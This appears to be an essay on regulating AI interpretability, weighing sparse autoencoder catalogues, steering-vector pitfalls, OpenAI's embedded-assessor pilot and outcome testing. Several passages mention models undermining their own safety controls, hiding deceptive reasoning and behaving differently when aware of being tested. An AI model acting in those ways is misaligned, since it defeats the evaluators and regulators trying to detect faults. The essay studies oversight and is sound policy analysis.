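If a legislature had required developers in 2024 to file a catalogue of sparse autoencoder features for every large model, they would still be filing these catalogues in late 2026, while part of the field argued that the neurons could have been read directly. By Amodei's figures, a catalogue of 30 million features would cover at most 3% of the concepts in a model that contains a billion. The catalogues would have some value, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in June. But the law would have committed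 money and staff to one side of an open scientific question, and a rule written around neurons today could become outdated just as quickly.

In a second change, two of the leading teams have stopped treating a full account of a network as their main task, and a law that demanded complete understanding would not have reflected this. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

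If the law names a method and requires every developer to run it with the same settings, developers cannot choose whichever method gives the most flattering result, and a regulator can compare companies. The commentary on Regulation B comes close to naming a method for scorecards, but a scorecard's arithmetic hardly changes, while the methods for interpreting large models change from year to year.

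### Whether the history of LIME and SHAP would repeat itself

Mechanistic interpretability could have the same problems as earlier explanation software. A developer can choose which parts of the network to study, which inputs to use and which findings to report, much as a lender can choose a comparison group for SHAP. Outsiders can't repeat the work on a model whose internals they can't access. Most of the published evidence on neurons comes from open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques carry over to models with secret designs. A neat label such as "Colorado neuron" also sounds very plausible, even if it is incomplete.

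Interventions can mislead too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Someone who had tried only one strength would have named the vector after one task, and the experiment would have appeared to confirm that name. Similarly, the Golden Gate demonstration shows that strengthening a feature changes the output, but further tests are needed to show that the model uses the feature that way in ordinary conversations.

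A refused applicant has no way to test the numbers from LIME or SHAP, though, whereas a claim about a network's parts predicts the result of a further experiment that anyone with access can run. Interpretability findings are also read by specialists, who have months to spend and can catch errors that a customer who receives only a letter can't. Still, data scientists' over-trust of earlier tools shows that expertise alone is not enough.

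Most of the advantage therefore depends on access, which some outsiders have begun to get. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine their own safety controls, and examining whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. They may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.

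This is a clear improvement on the history of SHAP, because no refused borrower ever had an expert inside the bank, but it is a limited one. OpenAI selected the assessors and agreed terms with them, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it gains if regulators come to trust such methods. OpenAI's programme includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, but a regulator would want assessors that the developer had not picked.

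### Designs for a rule

A legislature could require a demonstrated level of faithfulness but leave the choice of method to developers, who could then change methods without waiting for a new law. A developer would state what some part of its model does, and an assessor would test the claim by intervening on the model. Goodfire's repair test shows that such a requirement is technically conceivable.

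The pass mark would be hard to choose because an average can hide the case that matters. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. If that role accounts for one activation in a thousand, a description that mentions only Colorado is right 99.9% of the time and would pass almost any threshold. A tendency to deceive people could be equally rare. Developers would also learn to pass the test, and Chung and colleagues warn of a system in which "scientific standards are replaced with legalistic thresholds".

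Requiring language models to be interpretable would extend Rudin's argument about models used in credit and criminal justice. OpenAI has tried to build interpretable language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a network's connections to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few left. They then removed everything a given task did not need and could often understand what remained. According to the paper's announcement, the eventual aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

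The best objection to legally requiring readable language models is that doing so now would ban every leading one, and no readable substitute exists. The objection is much weaker against a law limited to particular decisions. Chung and colleagues read American credit law as already excluding models when a lender can't isolate the main reasons for their decisions, and think this works only because the law covers such a narrow activity. A bank could comply by scoring applicants with a readable model, and still use a language model for its correspondence.

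A regulator using outcome tests would ignore explanations and examine what the model does. It could compare refusal rates between groups, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, or change the facts named in a refusal letter and rerun the decision. The second test would have caught the misleading advice to the family with the home. For a general-purpose model, assessors would look for dangerous behaviour across thousands of situations.

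Such tests can reveal a fault much more easily than they can rule one out. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures a day for a model that handles a billion daily requests. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons to distrust tests of the finished product. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, before outsiders usually see it. Interpretability is attractive because it might reveal a tendency that the model does not display in tests.

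The remaining option is to require nothing yet, or only disclosure, as Amodei proposed. This avoids writing an immature science into law and inviting symbolic compliance. Published accounts of what each company tried would also help a later legislature write a better rule.

But Amodei's own forecasts count against waiting for long. In 2025 he thought that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. If interpretability takes five to ten years, a legislature that waits for it to mature will act years after companies have started using the models it wants to regulate. In the meantime, outside scrutiny depends on what developers choose to allow. Altman pledged employee-level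 access on 12 September 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot that followed but judged that it fell short of the pledge.
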